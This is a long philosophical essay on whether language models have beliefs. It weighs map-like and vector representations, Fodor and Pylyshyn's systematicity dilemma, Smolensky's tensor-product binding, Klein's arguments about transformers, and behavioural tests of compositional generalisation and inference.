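Representationalists can also hold that belief requires internal representations without requiring them to be sentence-like. Chalmers proposes that researchers look for "generalised propositional attitudes", which include attitudes to contents that aren't structured like sentences. A mouse's map-like representation of places can be accurate or inaccurate, and we might specify its content as a spatial structure or a set of possible worlds. When the mouse relies on the map, Chalmers counts it as endorsing that content. He extends the category as far as a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. A language model can therefore easily have generalised attitudes of some kind, and the useful questions are which ones it has and what they do.

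The main objection to map-like belief was that ordinary maps can't express negation or disjunction. Elisabeth Camp's *Thinking with Maps* (2007), the best-known defence of map-like thought, argues that extra devices, such as a special colour for what is absent, would let maps express more. This partly answers the objection, but claims that aren't about any particular place remain hard to map.

A small transformer trained on the board game Othello seems to have something like a map of the board. Li and colleagues gave it only lists of moves, not the rules or any description of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could be used to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When Li's team altered the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. The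 content of such a state might be that a black disc is on e4, but its vehicle could work like a diagram of the board. These results don't require the model to have a symbol for "black" that it could also use to think about cats. Other researchers have suggested that the model uses thousands of narrow rules to choose moves from the board position, so it may represent the board well and still reason about it piecemeal.

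Vectors can also represent degrees of belief, or credences. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences produced by processes with hidden states. If a process has three hidden states, an ideal observer who knew the process would assign a probability to each state after each symbol. Since the three probabilities sum to one, they fix a point in a triangle. They found that the transformers' activation vectors had the geometry such points should have, even when that geometry was a fractal. Goldstein and Levinstein regard these vectors as, in effect, the transformer's credences. What a vector represents depends on its position in the space, and no part of it has to stand for a subject or a predicate.

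A state that represents something might still not be a belief, since people also represent things that they merely suppose or want to be true. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), beliefs differ from those other states in the standards of correctness that govern them.

### Four requirements, none of them about syntax

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) tried to specify when a representation in a language model is belief-like. They accept that many accounts of belief require no internal representation, and they look for one mainly for practical reasons. An experimenter can test whether a person thinks P more likely than Q by offering a choice between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it, but researchers can inspect its activations. They would look for an internal marker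 of whether a sentence is true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, that the model uses in deciding what to write.

When a probe finds a candidate belief representation, Herrmann and Levinstein judge it by four requirements, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy.* The probe's readings should mostly be correct on questions whose answers the model ought to know. We attribute beliefs partly to explain why the model performs so well, and true beliefs would help explain that. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training data, which would allow for a model trained on falsehoods. They rejected this because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model trained on much of the internet should believe.

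Coherence requires that a model that believes Paris is in France also disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and that its degrees of belief roughly obey the laws of probability. Rewording a sentence shouldn't change the measured belief, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Coherence also includes what Herrmann and Levinstein call richness, which means that a method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" should work for the two joined by "and".

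Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement is that the representation and the method of reading it should be the same for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. A direction in activation space that indicated truth for cities and falsehood for numbers would fail. They describe this requirement as pragmatic. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation that researchers could use to read its beliefs on new topics.

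Under the *use* criterion, the model should rely on the representation the way a believer relies on a belief. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella into the rain rather than a newspaper, and researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the representation. But use is generally hard to test, because a belief's effect depends on the believer's goals. Honest and dishonest advisers both do better with true beliefs, but they give different advice.

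None of the four concerns syntax. A model could meet them all with a single number for each sentence, even if the state that carried the sentence's content had no parts. Richness may look like an exception, but it only requires that the method cover compound sentences, however the model represents them. (Early probes failed on a much simpler matter, since their readings became unreliable when researchers added negated sentences.)

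Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models have representations, but much less confident that these have the role of beliefs. They take five conditions for representation from the philosophical literature and argue that language models meet all of them: internal states carry information about the world, cause the model's outputs, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection, such as training. But even on Fodor's view, a belief must also combine with desires to guide action, and a representation that guides a model under one prompt but not another may not qualify. They expect representationalists to settle the question more easily than interpretationists, since researchers can examine a model's internal states directly.

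### Whether content without structure can explain inference

A follower of Fodor could accept all four requirements but object that they describe coherence without explaining it. Suppose a model has a degree of belief of 0.9 in A and 0.8 in B. The laws of probability require its degree of belief in "A and B" to be between 0.7 and 0.8. If the model has three unrelated states for the three sentences, training may have set the third to 0.75, but nothing about the states themselves would have prevented 0.95. A mechanism that could identify A and B as parts of "A and B" could keep its answers within the limits, even for pairs it had never encountered. On this argument, sentence-like structure explains how someone's beliefs stay consistent as they acquire new ones, but it isn't part of the definition of belief.

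However, a system could also stay consistent by assigning probabilities to complete possibilities:

| | B is true | B is false |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| A is false | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first row adds up to 0.9, the probability of A, and the first column adds up to 0.8, the probability of B. The probability of "A and B" is 0.75, the top left number, and the probability of "A or B" is 0.95, the sum of every number except the bottom right one. All such answers must be coherent, although the system has no symbol for "and" or "or". Its parts stand for possibilities rather than for Paris or Proust. The vectors that Shai and colleagues found seem to be of this kind.

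This reply works best for small domains. Each independent yes-or-no question doubles the number of possibilities, so 20 questions produce more than a million. No one could store a table of all the possibilities for everything a language model can discuss. The table would also give every theorem a probability of one, whether or not anyone had proved it. A system with broad knowledge needs a more compact method, and one obvious way is to represent each person, place or property once and reuse that representation. The objection is therefore serious for language models, whose apparent knowledge is very broad, though it does not refute the view that beliefs can lack sentence-like parts.

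### Would a discovery about human belief apply to machines?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that psychological generalisations about human belief determine what belief is. If psychologists established that every human belief is a stored sentence that strengthens when left alone, then on this view a machine that didn't fit that pattern would have no beliefs. Shevlin thinks language models would probably not fit such generalisations, since they reflect quirks of human psychology. Chalmers considers this view chauvinistic. It would also exclude Martians who seemed to believe things but had different psychologies, and he doubts that the ordinary word "belief" is so restrictive.

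The opposite objection is that liberal philosophers change the subject. If they define a broader state that machines have and call it belief, they haven't shown that machines believe anything in the original sense. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Deflating Deflationism*. They call any state that meets the basic representationalist definition of belief an "F-belief", after Fodor. They concede that F-belief may leave out much of what is distinctive about human belief, but they think it is a real mental kind and not an arbitrary set of conditions. Their view would be more convincing if researchers found that systems with F-beliefs had other interesting things in common.

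Shevlin compares belief with vision. Light-sensitive cells in vertebrates and insects respond to light with opposite electrical changes. The vertebrate mechanism is essential to a theory of vertebrate vision, but we still say that bees can see. Some mental terms, such as "mental imagery", are tied more closely to a mechanism. People who report no mental imagery can still do tasks that others do by rotating an image in their minds, and we say that they do them without imagery, not that they have another kind of imagery. Shevlin thinks belief is more like vision, because we attribute beliefs based on long-term patterns of behaviour and know little about what produces those patterns.

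Grzankowski and colleagues also appeal to ordinary usage. Scientists excluded kelp from the plants, although people ordinarily call it one, but they still chose a category broad enough to cover most of what people call plants. Similarly, if people readily attribute beliefs to chatbots, a theory that denies chatbots have beliefs needs a good reason. This is weak evidence, as Grzankowski and colleagues partly acknowledge, because very simple chatbots, such as the 1960s program ELIZA, can also fool people.

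A liberal view also needs a lower limit, or chess computers will count as believers on a par with people. Shevlin answers that a chess computer's states concern only the game, while a language model's cover almost everything people write about and can combine to produce new conclusions. He suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as responsiveness to evidence and the range of inferences a state supports. Human beliefs vary in these ways too. Patients with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't seem to work out what else would have to be true if that were so.

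The imagined discovery would therefore not by itself show that machines lack beliefs, unless "belief" named the human mechanism or no other mechanism could do what beliefs do. The word probably doesn't name a mechanism, since people attributed beliefs to one another for thousands of years without knowing of one. But the claim that no other mechanism could do the job isn't chauvinistic, because if wide-ranging inference requires parts that recombine, it requires them in Martians and machines as well as in people. Discovering that human beliefs strengthen with time would not imply that machine beliefs must do the same, because a system could reason well with beliefs that stayed as they were.

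## Whether vectors can carry sentence structure: mathematical constructions and architectural arguments

If wide-ranging inference needs parts that recombine, a language model must either encode such parts in its vectors or do without them. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) posed a dilemma for attempts to explain the mind with neural networks. A network without structured representations leaves the systematicity of thought unexplained, while a network that has them merely implements a symbol system, which then provides the explanation. The networks of the time were tiny, but Millière and Buckner report that the fluency of language models has revived the debate.

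### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that can infer "A" from "A and B". The first writes symbols on a tape, and whenever something of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The second is a network in which activity in a node labelled "A and B" causes activity in another labelled "A". The expression "A and B" on the tape contains "A" as a part, but the node labelled "A and B" does not. The node's label is only a note for human readers, and shuffling the labels would not change how the network runs.

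Such a network needs a separate connection for every inference, so it could infer "A" from "A and B" but not "C" from "C and D". The design allows such gaps in any pattern, however arbitrary, but real minds don't seem to have them. A designer could add the missing connections, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a mechanism that would explain why we find only minds without the gaps.

Spreading a representation over many units doesn't give it the right kind of parts, since activity in one unit out of a thousand may mean nothing alone. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, also suggested features that combine a person with a role. A network could then represent that John loves Mary by activating three features: John-as-agent, loving and Mary-as-patient. But if it also represented that Bill hates Sally, the six active features would be the same as if John hated Mary and Bill loved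 Sally. More specific features, such as agent-of-loving-Mary, would remove the confusion, but the network would need roughly as many features as there are sentences. And a network with the feature John-as-agent would be no closer to having John-as-patient, because the two have nothing in common except their labels.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to networks that contain real symbols. A network can simulate a Turing machine, and it can then do what any symbol system does. They thought a theory of such a network would be worth having but would not be the new psychology some connectionists wanted, just as a molecular theory of rocks is not a new geology. Their argument threatens machine belief only if the model lacks real symbols, because a model that implemented a symbol system would have exactly what Fodor thought belief requires.

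In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that connectionists had already tried many times to represent structure, so the real disagreement had to be about something else. Smolensky (1990) showed in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* that nearly all of those attempts were special cases of one method.

### Binding by multiplication

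Suppose the vector for John is (1, 0) and the vector for Mary is (0, 1). If a network represented a sentence by adding the vectors for the people in it, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would both be (1, 1). If it also added vectors for their roles, (1, 0) for the agent and (0, 1) for the patient, both sentences would still be the same, (2, 2), because a sum doesn't record which person has which role.

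Smolensky's method multiplies each person by their role before adding. The tensor product of two vectors, written with the sign ⊗, is a table of every entry of the first multiplied by every entry of the second. Here each inner bracket is one row:

John ⊗ agent = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

Mary ⊗ patient = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

"John loves Mary" = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

The same steps give [[0, 1], [1, 0]] for "Mary loves John", so the two sentences now differ. (The verb could fill a third role, which this example leaves out.)

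To find out who does the loving, we multiply the table by the agent vector, taking the dot product of each row with (1, 0). The first table gives (1, 0), which is John, and the second gives (0, 1), which is Mary. To find John's role instead, we take the dot product of each column with his vector. This gives (1, 0), or agent, for the first sentence and (0, 1), or patient, for the second.

These answers are exact because the two role vectors are at right angles. If the patient vector is instead (0.6, 0.8), it overlaps with the agent vector, and "John loves Mary" becomes [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]. Multiplying by the agent vector then gives (1, 0.6), which is John plus 0.6 of Mary. Engineers call this error cross-talk. The network can still recover John exactly, as (1, 0), if it multiplies by (1, −0.75), because this vector has a dot product of 1 with the agent vector and 0 with the patient vector.

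Smolensky proved that this correction always works when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In N dimensions, at most N vectors can be linearly independent. A network can use more roles if some cross-talk is acceptable. For random role vectors with 1,000 entries, his formula gives an average overlap of about 0.025, so the expected errors would add up to the size of the correct answer at about 40 bindings. He considered this estimate very conservative, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

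Adding two sentences brings back the problem with Bill and Sally. If a network adds the tables for "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Sally", asking for the agent returns John plus Bill, and nothing shows which of them loves Mary. Smolensky noticed the same problem with strings of letters. One solution is to apply the method twice, first to build each sentence and then to bind it to a separate tag, such as "first fact" or "second fact". The parts can still be recovered from the result, unlike those of the feature agent-of-loving-Mary. But the table grows with each binding. The vectors in OpenAI's first GPT model had 768 entries, enough for a single 32-by-24 table, so a transformer that bound words to roles in this way would probably need a compressed version.

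Smolensky extended the method to phrases within phrases by giving each place in a branching tree its own role. In a tree for "John loves Mary", the left branch is "John", and the right branch splits into "loves" and "Mary". He defined a matrix that turns the vector for any tree, whatever words it contains, into the vector for its right branch, here "loves Mary", in a single multiplication. A second matrix returns the left branch, and another operation joins two trees into a larger one. Trees of unlimited depth would need infinitely many independent roles, so a finite network can handle them only approximately. People also struggle with deeply nested sentences, such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved".

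### Whether a recoverable part can be a cause

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that this didn't solve the problem. Someone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John", because one can't token a sentence, or produce an instance of it, without tokening its parts. But a network that holds a tensor product representation may, at a given moment, hold only the final sum and not the separate vectors for John and for the agent role. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that vectors that aren't present can't cause anything. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already required that the physical counterparts of symbols cause a system's behavior.

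The numbers in the table [[1, 0], [0, 1]] don't determine that its parts are John and Mary, because the same table is also the sum of (0.6, 0.8) ⊗ (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) ⊗ (−0.8, 0.6). John may seem to be present as the 1 in the top left corner, but only because the example uses such simple vectors.

The rest of the network can determine it, though. Suppose later layers use the agent vector to identify the lover and the patient vector to identify the loved one. If we subtract John ⊗ agent from the table and add Mary ⊗ agent, the network will name Mary as the lover, and its answer about who is loved won't change. If we subtract (0.6, 0.8) ⊗ (0.6, 0.8) instead, both answers turn into mixtures of John and Mary. Only the first division into parts therefore predicts the effects of changing one part at a time.

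This is ordinary evidence that the part makes a causal difference. If the network can find and replace each part separately, it is hard to see why it should matter to psychology whether the parts also have instances of their own, as words on a page do, though a critic can still insist that real parts must. Some philosophers treat this as an implementation detail that the language of thought hypothesis can ignore.

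Structure-sensitive processing requires both that the parts be recoverable and that the network's operations depend on them. A researcher might be able to recover John from a vector even if the network never does, and the structure would then be as idle as the text on Stich's imaginary screen. The matrix for the left branch comes close to the kind of operation needed, since it extracts the first part of any conjunction, however complex that part is. But it would also extract "A" from "A or B", which is an invalid inference. So the network must also check the connective and block the result unless the connective is "and". The MLP layers of a transformer could learn this check. A network that did all this would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's own standard, which is that a single operation gets from anything of the form "P and Q" to P.

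It would also seem to be an implementation of a symbol system, which Smolensky didn't want. He thought that a network that merely implemented symbolic AI might be faster and survive more damage, but would be just as brittle. In his view, most thought comes from networks satisfying many soft constraints at once rather than from step-by-step symbol manipulation, and symbolic descriptions of what these networks do are useful but often only approximate. This is a reasonable view of the mind, but it weakens his answer to the first half of the dilemma, because the less a network's processing follows the symbolic structure, the less that structure can explain why its thoughts are systematic.

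### Whether binding changes what it binds

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object instead that tensor products can simulate compositionality but don't preserve the identity of the original elements, and so lose role-filler independence.

They are right about the bound states. John ⊗ agent is [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and John ⊗ patient is [[0, 1], [0, 0]], and their dot product is zero. A probe that had learned to detect John only as an agent would not detect him as a patient. In a written sentence, "John" looks the same in both positions.

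The operations on these states do treat roles and fillers independently. Finding John's role, or the person in a given role, takes the same query vectors in either sentence, and the vector returned for each person is the same in both. Smolensky's tree matrices change only the roles and treat every filler alike. Tensor products therefore have role-filler independence if it means that the system can treat a part as the same wherever it occurs, but not if it means that the part must look the same wherever it occurs. The first reading seems more important for explaining thought, since this ability would allow someone who can think that John loves Mary to think the reverse. Researchers who look for one fixed pattern for John could therefore miss a systematic representation.

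### Klein's argument from the transformer's design

Even if vectors can carry sentence structure, transformers might not be able to build it. Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model*, argues that they probably can't. (He released the paper as an unfinished draft that he wasn't entirely happy with, though he stands by the general argument.)

Klein accepts that transformers represent facts about grammar, but asks whether they do so in the format that people use. He identifies a format by the operations it allows and by its invariants, which are what those operations leave unchanged. A set is *sublinear* because its members have no order. A list is *linear* because each item comes before or after every other. Trees and graphs are *supralinear* because they have more structure than a single ordering. Klein thinks cognitive science has shown that human language needs a supralinear format,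 starting with Chomsky's 1956 argument that a grammar needs more than transitions from one word to the next.

The first invariant applies to transformers in which every position can attend to every other. Shuffling the input vectors shuffles the output vectors in the same way but doesn't otherwise change them. Without information about position, such a model would give "John" the same vector in "John loves Mary" as in "Mary loves John". Designers therefore add position information to each word's vector. Klein says the vectors still form something like a bag of Scrabble tiles, with each tile's position written on it.

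The second invariant applies to the transformers behind most chatbots, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so adding words to the end of a text doesn't change the vectors for the words already there. Klein calls this *substring invariance* and thinks it limits the model to a linear format. In his example, "fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant", but the reader can't tell which until later in the sentence. A parser should then go back and attach the later words to "fish" correctly, but a transformer can't change what it has already computed at that position.

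Klein admits that this argument isn't conclusive. A model could build a tree without changing earlier vectors if each later position could carry the structure of the whole text so far. But he sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this, because a transformer applies the same operations at every position, and each position would have to support structures of any complexity.

Smolensky's construction partly answers this worry by showing how a single vector can encode a tree. A position also doesn't need to hold the whole tree, because attention can retrieve information from earlier positions. When it reaches "need", for example, the model could attend to "fish" and record in the current vector that "fish" is a verb. Any link between two words can be stored at the later word or after it, so the earlier vectors don't have to change.

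Klein's account of automata, idealised machines that read symbols one at a time, makes the inference from substring invariance look weaker still. He points out that adding a symbol to the end of any automaton's input leaves the earlier sequence of states unchanged. This includes automata with unlimited memory, some of which build trees, so this invariance can't show that a transformer is limited to lists.

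His argument about word order also holds only for a single layer. He says that a model of the second kind, without position information, is sensitive to which words came earlier but not to their order. This is true in the first layer. But if "John" comes before "Mary", the vector for "Mary" can take in information about "John", while the vector for "John" can't take in information about "Mary". Later positions can detect this difference from the second layer on.

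Klein is right that nothing in the transformer's design provides a ready-made tree. If a transformer uses one, training must have produced both the format and the operations that treat it as a tree. Trees in ordinary computers also depend on an added format and operations, since the memory itself is only a numbered list of cells.

### Shortcuts and written steps

Klein offers another explanation of how transformers could do so well without trees, based on work by Liu and colleagues in 2022. If a machine has an "on" button and an "off" button, its state after each press depends only on that press, so a transformer could calculate its states after each of 1,000 presses all at once instead of in order. Liu and colleagues call this a shortcut. According to a theorem from the 1960s, a chain of very simple automata can emulate any finite automaton, and Liu and colleagues showed that transformers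 can often compute the steps of such a chain in parallel. Klein suggests that a language model calculates the states of some automaton that could have produced its training text, and that this automaton needn't resemble anything in a human mind.

This could be true, but it doesn't settle the question of format. The states of a finite automaton can be trees, if their depth is limited. A transformer that found a shortcut to those states would represent trees, even though it hadn't built them one step at a time. The proposal is an alternative to inner sentences only if the states lack such structure, and we would have to look inside a model to find out.

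Shortcuts also have limits. Millière and Buckner note that complexity theory sets provable bounds on what transformers can compute, so they can't solve some problems unless people change their design or how they are run. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't add more when a problem requires more steps in sequence. Klein reports that Liu and colleagues expect some automata to have no shortcut. Tracking five cups as someone repeatedly swaps them is one of these hard cases, according to the mathematics behind their argument.

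A model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results. If it writes the order of the cups after every swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time, and the number of steps can grow with the length of the problem. In principle, a transformer could simulate a Turing machine this way, by writing a line for each step and looking back to find what it last wrote in the current cell. Its memory would be limited only by the length of text it could handle and the precision of its numbers.

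Klein's argument also has difficulty with models that write out intermediate steps. Substring invariance still holds as the model writes, since each new word leaves the earlier vectors unchanged, yet the whole process can build any tree that a symbol system can. Klein could reply that the tree is then in the text, not the residual stream, and that the text is only a string. But "[John [loves Mary]]" is also a string, and a program that uses the brackets to find the verb phrase treats it as a tree. On Klein's own account, a representation's format depends partly on how a system operates on it.

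### From possible networks to trained ones

These constructions show that a network of vectors could have sentence-like representations and reason with them, but not that training produces such a network. Smolensky chose his role vectors and worked out the matrices by hand, whereas a language model's training rewards only good predictions, however the model makes them.

Suppose a model has to learn who loves whom among 1,000 people. It could store a separate pattern for each of the 999,000 ordered pairs of different people, or it could learn 1,000 vectors for people and two for roles. The second method takes far less storage and would also work for pairs that never occurred in training. This is a good reason to expect training to favour reusable parts when there are many combinations to learn. The reason is weaker when a few combinations account for most of the text. A model could also use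 both methods, storing common sentences whole and composing rare ones.

A model might also reuse parts within one kind of sentence but not across kinds. For instance, its agent role for "loves" might be unrelated to its agent role for "owes money to". It would then be systematic about both love and debt but have no general notion of an agent. We cannot determine from Smolensky's theorems or the bounds from complexity theory whether a particular model is like this. Researchers have found trained models that bind names to attributes by adding vectors, so at least some binding emerges from training.

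On Fodor's view, even a tensor product that perfectly encoded "John loves Mary" would be a belief only if it were in the model's "belief box", meaning that it played the role of a belief in the model. A model might form the same tensor product while processing a novel, without believing that John loves Mary.

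## Behavioural tests of systematic thought and inference in language models

If training has given a language model reusable parts, the model should handle combinations that were not in its training data. Its conclusions should also depend on how the premises are put together, not on what the premises are about. Researchers can test both predictions without looking inside the model. The ability of AI systems to reason this way is no longer much in doubt, since in 2026 they produce long mathematical proofs that computers have checked step by step. It is still an open question which format of representation underlies this ability.

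### New combinations of familiar parts

For years the standard test was SCAN, a set of artificial commands that Lake and Baroni published in 2018. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives an example in the same style. In training, a network learns that "jump twice after run" means RUN JUMP JUMP and that "run and turn left" means RUN LTURN. It must then translate "jump twice and turn left", which it has never seen, as JUMP JUMP LTURN. Early networks failed such tests even when they had learned every word (*KamonBench*, 2026). Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that networks without structured representations could have gaps of this kind.

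Modern language models mostly pass SCAN. But *ORDER* (2026) attributes this to SCAN's rules appearing in ordinary text, which means a model has in effect practised them. A fairer test needs rules the model can't have seen in training.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on a long series of miniature languages, each with its own nonsense words and hidden rules. They gave the network some worked examples in each language, then tested whether it could translate new phrases into strings of colours. They presented its high scores as evidence that a standard network can be systematic.

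In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this network, and their version translated 95.2 per cent of 2,000 new phrases correctly. However, 178 of the 200 test languages used combinations of rule forms that had already appeared in training, so most of the test involved fitting new words into familiar patterns.

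Willkomm and colleagues then showed the network examples of two rules from one language. Rule f reversed the order of the two phrases it joined, and rule g kept it. The network correctly answered at least 90 per cent of phrases that used each rule once. But it got none of the f-g-f phrases right, and under 3 per cent of the g-f-g phrases. When the researchers split the f-g-f problems into two parts and asked about each separately, the network got both parts right 98.8 per cent of the time. This is like being able to work out 3 + 4 and 7 × 2 but not (3 + 4) × 2. In about four cases out of five, its answer to the whole phrase would have been right if all three rules had been f.

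The phrases the network failed on were no longer than those in training and used the same kinds of rule. A network with a general operation for applying a rule to any phrase, however complex, should have handled them, so the failure is good evidence that this network had no such operation. The failure is much weaker evidence about large language models. Willkomm and colleagues suspect that these models have the same weakness and that the breadth of their training data hides it, but they didn't test this, and nobody yet knows how people would do on these problems.

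More practice seems to help larger models. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that Gemma 3-1B and Llama 3-8B became significantly better at predicting the output of computer code after fine-tuning on data that included equivalent compositions. The models may only have learned more patterns, but the improvement is also consistent with their having acquired a general operation, since practice is how a network would acquire one.

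### When form and content conflict

The mechanism that inferred "the match is off" did not use the meanings of "rain" or "match". If a system's inferences all worked that way, it would judge arguments equally well whether or not it found their conclusions believable. Believability does affect how well people judge arguments, which psychologists call a content effect. For example, people tend to accept the invalid argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true.

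Language models, like people, tend to confuse whether an argument is valid with whether it is plausible. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists earlier studies that found this bias in syllogisms, the Wason card-selection task and several rules of propositional logic. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found it in most of the models tested, although those models judged validity more accurately than plausibility, the reverse of the human pattern.

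*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the 960 syllogisms used in a 2026 competition as balanced between valid and invalid and between believable and unbelievable. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), by one of the competing teams, found a large content effect in a small model, Qwen 3 4B. The model was more useful when it only translated the arguments into logical formulas and left the inference to a theorem prover. The paper also warns that the competition's data and scoring may not reliably separate a real content effect from noise.

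Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, can err in the opposite direction. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models and three ordinary ones on 200 short arguments of ten kinds. One argument starts from the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5 and concludes that if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. This is valid in classical logic, where any conditional with a false first half is true, but nearly everyone rejects it in everyday reasoning. On arguments of this kind, the reasoning models agreed with the everyday verdict close to 0 per cent of the time, and telling them to use common sense only partly corrected the bias. In a similar case about the Eiffel Tower and Socrates, one model rewrote "if P then Q" as "not P or Q" and derived its answer from that.

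By itself, neither result is strong evidence about the format of a model's internal representations. Content effects can't show that a system lacks inner sentences, because people show these effects too, and Fodor's theory attributes inner sentences to people. A model that follows the rules of classical logic in writing may have learned them from textbooks, and the process that chooses each word may work quite differently.

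### Reading off an order and working it out

Some behavioural tests can distinguish representational formats, because different formats lead to different mistakes. Most people can tell immediately that windmills are larger than toasters, although they have probably never compared the two. If they hear that Max is shorter than Leo but taller than Owen, and that Zoe is shorter than Owen, they need a moment to work out that Leo is taller than Zoe. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose that people make the first judgement by comparing positions on a learned scale and the second by linking premises step by step.

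Greater distance between two items should make them easier to compare for a model that places items on a scale, and harder for one that chains premises. If each position on the scale is slightly uncertain, the first item is easier to tell from the sixth than from the second. In a chain of premises, every extra link is another chance to go wrong. If each link has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a chain of two succeeds about 90 per cent of the time and a chain of six about 74 per cent.

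In one experiment, 40 people learned an order of seven items, then answered questions about those items and about new ones whose relations were shown on the screen. When two items were further apart in the order, accuracy was higher for learned items but lower for new ones. Russin and colleagues then asked language models about familiar orders, such as countries by population, and about invented people whose heights were given in the prompt. Of 18 models, 15 showed the same opposite effects of distance. When the models could write out their reasoning, 18 of 19 wrote more text for the new orders than for the familiar ones, and wrote more as the distance grew.

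Researchers gave language models premises that contradicted what the models had learned, such as "trucks are larger than windmills". In 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject, immediate answers were more accurate when the premises matched the real order than when they reversed it. Written reasoning improved the answers to reversed problems in 98 of the 110.

A model can compare windmills and toasters by their positions on a size scale, without a stored sentence about the pair or a symbol for "larger than", yet it would be natural to say that it believes windmills are larger. Some of a model's beliefs may therefore have no sentence-like form, while the same model may use something closer to one when it reasons from new premises. The claim about reasoning is less certain, because the models did much of the step-by-step work in text they wrote.

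### The thesis that language models only associate

In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably only make associations and never draw inferences. They leave open whether the models think.

On the theory of inference closest to Fodor's, a thinker infers a conclusion from a premise when the premise has the structure that a built-in rule requires and the thinker moves to the conclusion because of that structure. Association needs no rule, only an existing link, like the one through which PARIS brings FRANCE to mind. A system could therefore have sentence-like thoughts without inferring one from another, if it moved between them only by links that ignored their structure.

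Gottlieb and colleagues test whether a transition is an association by asking what can change it. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, and then vomits. The smell will keep making them feel sick even after they learn that the fish had been poisoned. Reasons don't break the link, but extinction and counterconditioning can. In extinction, a dog trained to salivate at a bell stops salivating after repeatedly hearing it without getting food. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value to the link. If only these two methods can directly change a transition, it is probably an association.

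Suppose a model says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas. Its developers could train it on more text in which the two rarely appear together, which Gottlieb and colleagues would count as extinction. They could give the answer low scores during fine-tuning, which would count as counterconditioning. They could also raise the "temperature", which makes the choice of words more random but doesn't target this mistake. Or a user could write, "Baltimore is not in Texas."

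Gottlieb and colleagues deny that the last of these gives the model a reason it can act on, though it looks like one. They argue that a reason moves a thinker only if the thinker believes it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, which do not change during a conversation. They also consider whether a message might rationally redirect the model's attention. On the account of attention they use, that would require the attention to result from an inference, which is what is in dispute.

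The argument from frozen weights is weaker than it looks because it covers only standing beliefs. Gottlieb and colleagues also count occurrent judgements as thoughts, and a model could have those in its activations. A man with severe amnesia, who forms no lasting memories, can still follow an argument and change his mind during a conversation. It would be odd to say that nothing we told him could be his reason for changing it. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that he has a short-lived belief and the model doesn't, but they would need grounds other than the frozen weights.

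Models change their answers when presented with opposing arguments. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues. They asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. The models then debated the issue, faced another model's attempts at persuasion, or read about the subject. Afterwards, their stated views had shifted significantly, and their choices had shifted to match.

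Reasons produce this sort of change, but repetition or social pressure might too. A stricter test would keep the words the same and vary only the structure. The reversed premises come close to this, since "trucks are larger than windmills" and "windmills are larger than trucks" contain the same words. With written reasoning, models usually moved towards the answer that the premises supported. A bare link between TRUCK and WINDMILL can't explain why a model would draw opposite conclusions from the two sentences.

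Gottlieb and colleagues could say that the associations hold between broader patterns, which include word order. But associations that tracked which thing was larger in any new set of premises would function as inference. Some philosophers would accept this. Buckner, for example, treats inference as a refined kind of association. The thesis that models only associate is more plausible for their immediate answers, where prior knowledge often overrode the premises, than for answers they reach by writing out steps.

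### Asserting something and denying that one believes it

Moore's paradox is that some sentences could be true but can't sensibly be asserted. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since people are often unaware of rain, but anyone who asserts it presents themselves as believing that it is raining. A system that understood this connection between assertion and belief should find the sentence odd, and should see why it isn't odd when the speaker is only reading it aloud.

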